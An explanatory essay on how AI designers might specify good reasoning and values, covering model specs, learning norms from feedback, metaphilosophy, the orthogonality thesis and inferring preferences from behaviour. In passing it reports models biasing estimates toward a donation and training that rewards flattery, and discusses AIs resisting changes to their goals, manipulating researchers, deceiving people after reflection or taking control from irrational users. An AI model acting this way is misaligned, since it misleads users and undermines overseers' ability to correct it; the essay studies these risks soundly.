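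The documents differ most in how much they leave to the model's judgment. OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority that determines who may override it. Users can override many of the rules about truth-seeking, for instance by asking for a one-sided essay, so these rules are largely defaults for what the model says. Anthropic relies more on cultivating good judgment. It acknowledges that clear rules "make violations easier to identify", but warns that such rules often don't cover new situations.

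OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of evaluations that measure how well models follow the Spec. Such tests suit rules about what a model says better than rules about how it thinks. For example, Betley and colleagues found that Claude's estimates were biased when a donation was at stake. A norm about convenient conclusions should prevent this bias, but a grader who compared one answer at a time with the constitution wouldn't notice it.

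*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google researchers, puts more weight on outside checks. It calls for AI agents that demonstrate competence and intellectual virtue, but also "robust falsifiability", and for technical systems that record where information came from.

### Learning the norms from people

People learn most norms without reading them in a document. Children learn to speak correctly from adults who make mistakes and can't state all the rules of grammar, and some end up speaking better than their teachers. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski wants machines to learn norms of reasoning in a similar way. His *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) explains what such a learner would need.

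Designers have no perfect *loss function*, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. If they train an AI to please its raters, for example, they get flattery. They could instead train it to learn what the raters really value, but this learning also needs a loss function, which will have flaws too. Each further level of learning they add has the same problem. People can give feedback on only a few levels, so Demski wants the system to learn at every level and apply what it learns at one level to the others.

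People also give imperfect feedback, so they should be able to tell the system how sure they are of a correction, and the system should be able to reinterpret old feedback. If it detects that its raters have favoured agreeable answers, it should give their past choices less weight.

People also need a way to criticise the process that produced an answer. For example, someone who doesn't know how many spots giraffes have can still object to a model that keeps revising its estimate until it helps a good cause.

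The simplest Bayesian version of this idea fails. Suppose a system is unsure which of three habits is right:

| Habit | Probability before | After a person rejects the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift an estimate if that helps a charity | 40% | 0% |
| Shift an estimate if that helps a political cause | 40% | 67% |
| Ignore what the estimate would help | 20% | 33% |

When a person rules out the habit of helping charities, Bayes' rule divides its probability among the other habits in proportion to their existing probabilities. The habit of helping political causes therefore becomes more likely, even though anyone who objects to bias for charities would surely object to that too. Demski wants a system that learns from one rejected habit to distrust similar ones.

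A designer could add a supervising component that learns which habits people reject, but the supervisor might have bad habits too, and people would have no way to correct them. Demski wants feedback to reach the whole process, including the part that interprets feedback. A reader thought a few people might build this in a few years of part-time work, by having the system log its thoughts and adding a component that reads the log and can modify the whole system, including itself. Demski agreed that it might not take many years, but pointed out that how much the system trusts a hypothesis could then depend on how much it trusts that same hypothesis. A single observation could set off a series of further revisions, and it is unclear how these would fit with Bayes' rule.

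Demski's first attempt at an algorithm had a related weakness. A harmful component at the start could choose successors that looked benign but contained subtle faults, and then disappear. Feedback on the finished system would no longer reach the component that caused the faults.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that people can give good feedback at high levels. When they think abstractly, they often overlook points that would be obvious in a concrete case. He suggested that a system with a reasonable idea of how to be helpful might do well enough without learning at every level. His doubt matters because this approach relies on people to notice errors, and a model's written steps often leave out what shaped its answer.

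### Choosing norms by their track record

People can often recognise a correct forecast even if they can't say which method of forecasting is best. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, has proposed a plan that takes advantage of this. Bentham's Bulldog describes it as follows:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AIs with different epistemic constitutions. One might trust intuitions about particular cases where another trusts general principles, or care more about simplicity and less about fitting every piece of data.
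2. They test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. They put uncheckable questions, such as those of ethics, to the AIs that did best.

The designers don't have to know beforehand which norms are good. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Shulman was optimistic about hard questions, partly because some people do better than others even on subjects usually left to personal judgment. He reasoned that there must be some skill involved, which an AI could improve on.

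The plan works only if success carries over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the AIs' abilities on the two kinds of question follow bell curves, and that developers pick the AI that is best on the checkable kind. The table shows how far above average it should be, in standard deviations:

| | Best of 10 AIs | Best of 100 AIs |
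| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability on checkable questions | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Ability on uncheckable questions, if the correlation is 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Ability on uncheckable questions, if the correlation is 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Ability on uncheckable questions, if the correlation is 0 | 0 | 0 |

If test scores correlate only weakly with performance on uncheckable questions, the winner does very well on the test but only slightly better than average on the uncheckable questions. Nobody can measure this correlation directly, because that would require the answers to those questions.

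There is some reason to expect a weak correlation. Two AIs might use the same methods in physics and differ only in how far they trust moral intuitions. They could disagree about whether it is good to create more happy people and still get the same score on every physics problem, just as "green" and "grue" fit every emerald found before 2030 equally well.

Developers could at least test whether success on one kind of checkable question carries over to another, for example by choosing an AI for its record in mathematics and seeing how well it forecasts elections. They could also record what each AI believes about open questions and check those beliefs once the answers are known, as became possible for the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

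The evidence from current models is mixed. Gemma's training on flights carried over to hotels and shopping. Reasoning modes helped with probability puzzles but didn't reliably reduce biases of judgment. Neither result concerns ethics or superintelligent systems.

Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, accepts that correct answers in ethics may require the right starting intuitions, which a test in physics wouldn't reveal. He thinks the plan still comes about as close as possible to getting them. A reader on the Forethought site objected that people don't have to rely on extrapolation alone, because they can also ask whether an AI's norms are plausible in themselves and adjust for known differences between physics and ethics. Adelstein suggested adding philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident about. The reader called this an improvement but pointed out that somebody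 still needs a method for deciding which answers count as right.

### Understanding how philosophy makes progress

That missing method is the main concern of Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argues that a good long-term future depends on answering many philosophical questions that people find very hard. He lists five ways this might happen:

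- People solve the important problems themselves and program in the answers.
- They come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
- AIs learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or use simulations of them.
- Everyone agrees to halt technological progress before settling space, and people spend thousands or millions of years thinking.
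- AIs accept correction from their users, and enough users care about getting philosophy right.

Dai thinks competition and human weaknesses make each of these likely to go wrong somewhere. One reader replied that such lists often reflect a lack of imagination. For example, Soviet physicists avoided a class of theories for years because of a mathematical flaw that seemed fatal. One of those theories became the most precise in physics, although the flaw remains. Dai answered that when every plausible approach to a problem looks difficult, this is some evidence that the problem is hard. He also granted a significant chance that a fairly good future doesn't need much philosophy, but he didn't want to rely on it.

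An understanding of philosophical reasoning, which Dai calls *metaphilosophy*, would be the most complete specification of the four. Logicians understand proof so well that a small kernel can check 17 million lines without reference to their meaning. Nobody has a comparable kernel for philosophy. No known rules determine when an absurd conclusion should lead someone to give up a premise, or whether an argument is good or only persuasive. Dai presents this understanding as a goal and doesn't claim to have reached it.

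Shah was more optimistic in his exchange with Dai. He argued that people could first build an AI that accepts correction and then work on metaphilosophy with its help, which should be easier than doing it alone. Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that is bad at philosophy wouldn't be much help with it. Shah saw no reason to expect AIs to be that bad. He expected them to have strengths and weaknesses similar to those of humans, because developers were training them in a way that resembled how humans acquired their abilities. They could also learn from a great deal of philosophical writing.

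Dai's best argument is that engineers find out when they are wrong, because a bridge falls down or an experiment fails, while philosophers get no such correction. Dai concludes that developers can push AI much harder in technology than in philosophy before it goes wrong. Shah agreed with this for AIs that work on the problems directly. Mathematics has since supported Dai's argument, because proof checkers give AIs the reliable correction that philosophy lacks. Forethought later interviewed Dai about whether AIs' wisdom will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

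Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks that AIs might become competent at philosophy by default. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but the general intelligence that resulted let them make some progress in philosophy, and superintelligence might bring the same ability as a by-product. He isn't sure of this, and gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, treats such competence as something developers should deliberately work towards.

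Adelstein suggests that if AIs don't learn to reason well by default, philosophers could grade them on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those AIs could grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if graders can recognise philosophy better than their own. That is plausible for small steps, since many people can see that a great philosopher's work is good without being able to produce it. But the graders might reward a style of argument that they merely find persuasive, and each generation would then pass that preference to the next.

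Dai asked how people would know whether an AI was improving their philosophy or misleading them, and Shah agreed that relying on an ability nobody understands is risky. Adelstein's answer is to use several methods and trust the conclusions they share. Agreement would be strong evidence if the AIs' errors were independent, but AIs that have all learned from the same human writing could easily make the same mistake.

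## How does specifying good reasoning connect with specifying values?

Even if one of these approaches let designers specify good reasoning completely, they would still have to decide what the AI should try to achieve, because valid inference doesn't determine any goals. For example, the toy kernel can derive "the river will be poisoned" from "if the factory runs all night, the river will be poisoned" and "the factory will run all night". People could use this theorem to protect the river or to poison it, depending on what they want.

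Specifying good reasoning is hard to separate from specifying values, because people show what they value through choices and statements that also depend on how well they reason.

### Can a perfect reasoner want anything at all?

Hume thought that our goals don't come from reason. In the same work where he raised the problem of induction, he wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He also complained that writers on morality move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining the step.

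The logician Arthur Prior found a technical exception in 1960 to the rule that facts alone can't imply what anyone ought to do. The inference from "Elizabeth owns a Honda" to "Elizabeth owns a Honda or everyone ought to sing" is valid. But it gives nobody a reason to sing, because her owning a Honda makes the "or" statement true whether or not everyone ought to sing.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to machines. His *orthogonality thesis* is that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for minor exceptions, such as an intelligent mind that badly wants to be stupid and so doesn't stay intelligent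 for long. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build.

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover moral facts, and that anyone who fully grasps such a fact will be moved to act on it. *Superintelligence 9*, a set of reading-group notes on a later book by Bostrom, calls this the motivating belief objection. It fails if Hume was right that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom also has replies that don't depend on Hume. The machine might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan superbly without acquiring those beliefs. It might even be so unlike a human mind that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

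These replies are convincing for intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense, but it is less clear that such a machine would be a flawless reasoner. Derek Parfit imagined a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, and so prefers agony next Tuesday to a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. If he was right, some norms of reasoning apply to desires, and a machine that followed every norm of reasoning couldn't have just any goal. But logic and the probability axioms don't forbid the man's preference, so a designer who specified only those would not rule it out.

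### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Designers might avoid writing down goals by having an AI infer them from human behaviour. Most methods for this assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. But many human mistakes are systematic, so the AI has to work out people's biases as well as their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person with three mathematical objects:

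- The *reward function* R gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it.
- The *planner* p turns a reward function into behaviour. It contains all the person's skill and all their biases.
- The *policy* π is what the person does in each situation.

The three are related by

p(R) = π

An AI that watches somebody sees only π, and has to find p and R. Suppose a diner always chooses cake over salad. Here are three explanations that fit:

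| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Predicted choice | What a helpful AI would serve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | cake | cake |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | cake | salad |
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | cake | either |

Every possible reward function fits the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs that behaviour. Observation therefore can't rule out any reward function unless the AI already has some assumptions about the planner.

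More observation doesn't help, because the problem remains even when the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Suppose the AI learns that the diner orders salad when booking a day ahead and chooses cake only at the table. The diner may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation when they see the cake, or they may want cake and order salad in advance out of pointless guilt. Both theories predict the same behaviour but call for opposite kinds of help. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by one of the paper's authors, gave a more alarming example in which an AI might decide that people really want heroin, since they would seek more of it after trying it, and that avoiding it is their mistake.

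The AI also has no safe option. Suppose cake is worth 1 and salad −1, or the other way round. Always serving cake might be 2 points worse than the best choice, while choosing by coin toss is 1 point worse on average in both cases. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that if an AI knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

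### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists also have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer simple ones. Solomonoff's prior does this by halving a theory's weight for each extra bit in its program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the same approach fails for preferences. To see why, suppose that the shortest program that reproduces the diner's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. (The real figure would be enormous.)

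1. Running a planner on a reward function produces the diner's behaviour. This takes only a few extra bits of program, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than 1,000 bits.
2. The silly pairs are only slightly longer than that. For the rational planner, the program needs to add "give 1 to whatever the diner would do and 0 to everything else, then choose the highest". If that takes 20 bits, the total is 1,020.
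3. A realistic pair also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If such details take 300 bits, the total is 1,300, and the silly pair gets 2²⁸⁰ times as much weight.

Simplicity also can't reliably distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the correct pair of planner and reward function, and have the planner reverse them back before choosing, the new pair predicts the same behaviour. If the two pairs' descriptions differ in length by 3 bits, the prior can favour one over the other by at most eight to one, and observing more behaviour won't change those odds.

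The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by noting that judgments of what is irrational vary between cultures and even within one person. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo disputed it in a 2019 reply. He argued that the shortest program for a person's behaviour might itself combine wishes with a way of planning, because brains may work that way. Then the realistic pair would be about as short as any other, and the silly pairs would be slightly longer, since they wrap extra code around it. Kokotajlo also worried that a similar argument would stop scientists using simplicity to find the laws of physics. His reply makes the conjecture much less certain, but the reversed reward function is still about as simple as the correct one.

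The result also depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the correct planner and reward function, just as a computer could have a short instruction for "grue". Armstrong and Mindermann exclude these languages as unreasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A programmer would already have to know the correct pair to design a language that favoured it.

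### What a normative assumption adds

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what is rational or desirable that it can't learn by observing behaviour. For example, designers might assume that people who regret a choice usually chose against their own wishes. Then, if the diner sighs after the cake and says "I wish I'd had the salad", the AI has evidence for the temptation theory. But sighing and speaking are also behaviour, so the AI can learn from them only if it already assumes that they reveal what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions, because people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree.

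We would still need assumptions even if we could look inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling his bet with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. One possible algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high, because she wants the money. Another infers from Bob's confidence that he has the better hand, and calls because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. A programmer could tell these opposite goals apart by reading the code, but only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents that, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

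Disputes over which human biases are errors therefore become disputes over what people want. These disputes could also affect how much freedom an AI leaves people. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an AI trying to serve an irrational person's preferences would have a reason to take control away from that person.

Today's language models already depend on an assumption of this kind. Developers who train a model on human approval commonly assume that raters choose the better answer except for random error, using the formula

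P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If raters choose the flattering answer 55% of the time, the formula gives it a reward higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. The raters may have a systematic weakness for flattery, but the formula has no term for such a weakness, so training treats it as part of what they value.

### Learning biases and wishes together

Researchers have tried to estimate people's biases and wishes at the same time. In 2015 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman gave a program a short list of possible biases, including a tendency to overvalue immediate pleasures. The program could then account for someone setting out for a vegetarian café but stopping at a doughnut shop on the way. This works because the list excludes anti-rational and indifferent planners from the start.

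Rohin Shah and colleagues tested a more flexible method in 2019, in which a neural network learned the planner. The network started either from the assumption that people are close to rational or from some tasks where the rewards were known. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong biases, but the network approximated an exact planner so roughly that the losses outweighed the gains. They recommended combining learning with what psychologists know about human biases.

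Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan showed in 2021 that an irrational person's behaviour can reveal more about their wishes than a rational person's, provided that the observer models the irrationality correctly. But Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Dragan proved in 2022 that tiny, maliciously chosen errors in a model of human behaviour can cause unlimited errors in the inferred rewards. They also found plausible conditions under which the errors in the rewards stay proportional to the errors in the model. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate were more pessimistic in 2024, concluding that very mild errors in the assumed behaviour can lead to very large ones in the rewards.

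These results make the problem look more manageable than the 2017 theorem alone suggests, because inference can work with good assumptions about human reasoning. But they don't show how an AI could do without such assumptions.

### What people would want if they knew more

Another approach is to correct people's reasoning before asking what they want. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people we wish we were. It would act only where those wishes agreed.

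Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request, but he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. In this case, the diamond's location is the only fact needed to work out what a better-informed Fred would want.

In most cases, working out what a person would want if they knew more takes an account of good reasoning as well as facts. Suppose Fred wants to bet on the next ball from the urn, where 3 of the first 9 balls were red. From this evidence, one of the three urn reasoners would put the chance of red at 36%, and another would put it at 64%. If the AI imagines a Fred who reasons like the former, he wants to bet on white, and if like the latter, on red. The phrase "if he knew more" doesn't determine which Fred the AI should imagine.

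Deciding what counts as moral improvement is harder still. Yudkowsky imagines Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred claims he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes hatred never justifies killing. As Fred matured, his hatred would fade and the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of what Fred really wants. Most people would agree, but an AI would reach this verdict only if it treated Fred's belief about killing as something to keep and his hatred as something to correct.

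Yudkowsky recognised that someone has to define the process that extrapolates people's wishes, which he called the *dynamic*. He joked that a program could replace a person with a potted plant and interpret its waving leaves, and that calling this "extrapolation" wouldn't make it so. He wanted the process to follow people's own wishes about how their wishes should be extrapolated, and to be able to rewrite itself. But the AI would already need some process for finding out those wishes. As with Carroll's tortoise, some process has to be running at the start, and a bad one might meet its own standards.

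Under the proposal's safeguards, the AI would call a programmer or shut down, rather than guess, if a person's predicted wishes varied too widely or contradicted one another. It would also need much more agreement to do something than to refrain from it. These rules would limit the harm from unclear or contradictory predictions, but not from predictions made confidently that turn out to be wrong.

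### An AI's epistemology as a design choice

In a 2014 book, Bostrom listed four choices that any project to build a superintelligence should be able to justify:

- **Goal content:** what the AI should pursue, and how it should interpret the description of that goal.
- **Decision theory:** how it should choose between actions.
- **Epistemology:** what prior and other assumptions it should start from.
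- **Ratification:** whether people should review its plans before it carries them out.

Soares and Fallenstein divide the work similarly. One part of their research agenda is about agents that reason and decide reliably, and another is about specifying values.

Bostrom worried about an AI that reasons well almost everywhere, and so can accomplish a lot, but has one serious flaw in its epistemology. If its prior gave zero probability to an infinite universe, for example, no astronomical evidence could change its mind, and it might make terrible decisions. Solomonoff's prior has a flaw of this type, since it assumes that a program can describe the universe. With such a flaw, an AI could pursue even a perfectly specified goal in ways that its designers would find perverse.

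Bostrom was fairly optimistic about epistemology. He thought a superintelligence would have so much evidence that moderate differences between priors would hardly matter, so designers would only have to avoid extreme priors. The AI would mainly need to be sane enough to recognise its own failings, and could then gradually repair itself. He saw more danger in decision theory. For example, an AI that gives in to blackmail might not see the advantage of being known to refuse until somebody has already threatened it.

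His optimism is reasonable for questions that evidence bears on, since even very different versions of Carnap's rule nearly agreed after enough draws. But evidence can't remove a difference between priors that make the same predictions.

### Extending honesty to new cases

Designers can also give an AI its values in words, such as "be honest" and "don't manipulate people". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the January 2026 essay in a personal capacity, argues that the AI will need philosophy because people learned to use these words in ordinary situations, and advanced AIs will have to work out how they apply in very different ones. Philosophers do this when they look for a reflective equilibrium between a definition and their verdicts on unusual cases.

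There may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept such as moral acceptability to new cases. Carlsmith's example is using pigs for medical experiments. People who start from similar values can extend them differently, and each may want an AI to do it their way. Carlsmith therefore wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, the kind the people concerned would endorse after reflection. This makes good reasoning partly a matter of values, since different people might endorse different ways of reflecting.

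The most urgent case is manipulation. Suppose an AI can predict that a user will approve a plan if it uses one accurate description and reject the plan if it uses another. The AI can't settle the matter by asking the user which description would be manipulative, because the wording of that question might determine the answer too. It needs an idea of manipulation that works in situations no human has ever been in.

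Carlsmith expects superintelligent AIs to be able to do human-like philosophy, since they will be better than people at most things. Making them disposed to do it is harder. An AI that started out honest might reflect in a way that isn't human-like, decide that honesty was a mistake and begin deceiving people.

The essay also warns against exaggerating how much philosophy is needed:

- Developers don't have to build an AI fit to rule the universe, so its values needn't survive unlimited reflection. A slightly inhuman idea of honesty could be good enough in the cases that matter.
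- An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives.
- Many philosophical mistakes do limited harm. People make them all the time, and AIs that are unsure can often ask.

Carlsmith would therefore start with AIs that follow instructions and don't try to escape human control, and use their help on the harder philosophical questions. This order makes sense for decisions that can wait, such as how to settle space. Carlsmith acknowledges that it works less well for manipulation, because AIs that could help with research on manipulation might already be able to manipulate the researchers.

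### How much evidence is enough?

Values also affect how people should reason about matters of fact. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain and they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. In his example, people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake *inductive risk*.

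A short calculation shows how the costs set the standard. Let *a* be the cost of accepting a false claim and *r* the cost of rejecting a true one. If the claim has probability *p*, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × r. Accepting is better when

p > a ÷ (a + r)

If shipping a defective batch of buckles is 4 times as bad as scrapping a good one, the manufacturer should ship when it is more than 80% sure the batch is good. If releasing a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as discarding a safe one, the threshold is 99.9%.

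Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others weigh the consequences of error. This seems a good policy for an AI that answers questions for many different people. But Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports "90%" has decided that there is enough evidence for that number.

A finite machine also has to decide when to stop thinking. In the example of George Washington's election, three steps of thought were best, but if errors were twice as bad, a fourth would be worth taking. So the best way for such a machine to reason depends on how bad its errors would be.

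Heather Douglas has argued since 2000 that these judgments arise throughout research. In one of her examples, experts examined the same slides of rat livers to see whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer, and disagreed about which slides showed tumours. Somebody has to classify the borderline slides before anyone can calculate a probability. Calling them all cancerous would tend to exaggerate the danger, and calling them all healthy would tend to hide it.

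Douglas argues that values can legitimately help to decide how much evidence is enough, but must not take the place of evidence. The models that shifted their giraffe estimates to help a good cause broke this rule. A model could reasonably check its estimate more carefully because a donation depended on it, but the donation was no evidence about how many spots giraffes have, so it shouldn't have moved the estimate.

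### Where the two tasks differ

Developers can test much of an AI's reasoning against events. If it gives a 70% chance of rain, they can wait a day and calculate its Brier score. Carlsmith points out that they can get similar evidence about its predictions of the distant future by grading the same AI on shorter-range forecasts. Moral judgments can't be tested against events in this way. Researchers can find out which moral opinions people share, but this doesn't show that those opinions are right.

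People with opposite values can also agree on how to test predictions. Someone who loves cake and someone who hates it both benefit from knowing what is on the menu. Carlsmith thinks different alien species might develop similar methods for predicting whether a technology is safe, whereas human ethics may depend on peculiarities of human psychology.

When two scientific theories make identical predictions, the choice between them usually has no practical consequences. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this with a theory that invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. An engineer could use the angel theory and build the same satellites. Two theories of what the diner wants can also make identical predictions, but an AI will serve cake if it acts on one and salad if it acts on the other.

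An AI is also more likely to cooperate when people correct its beliefs than when they correct its goals. Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, so a capable AI will usually try to replace its false ones. But Bostrom argues that most agents have a reason to keep their final goals, since an agent is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer has. The sand-counting AI would accept a better map of Boracay but resist attempts to change its goal. One exception is an AI whose prior gives the truth zero probability, since it would see no reason to change its beliefs.

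The contrast is weakest for factual questions that no observation can settle. Whether a crab feels pain may be one of them, if every theory of consciousness makes the same predictions about what crabs do. Two AIs with identical forecasting records could disagree about it indefinitely, and their answers would affect how they treated crabs.
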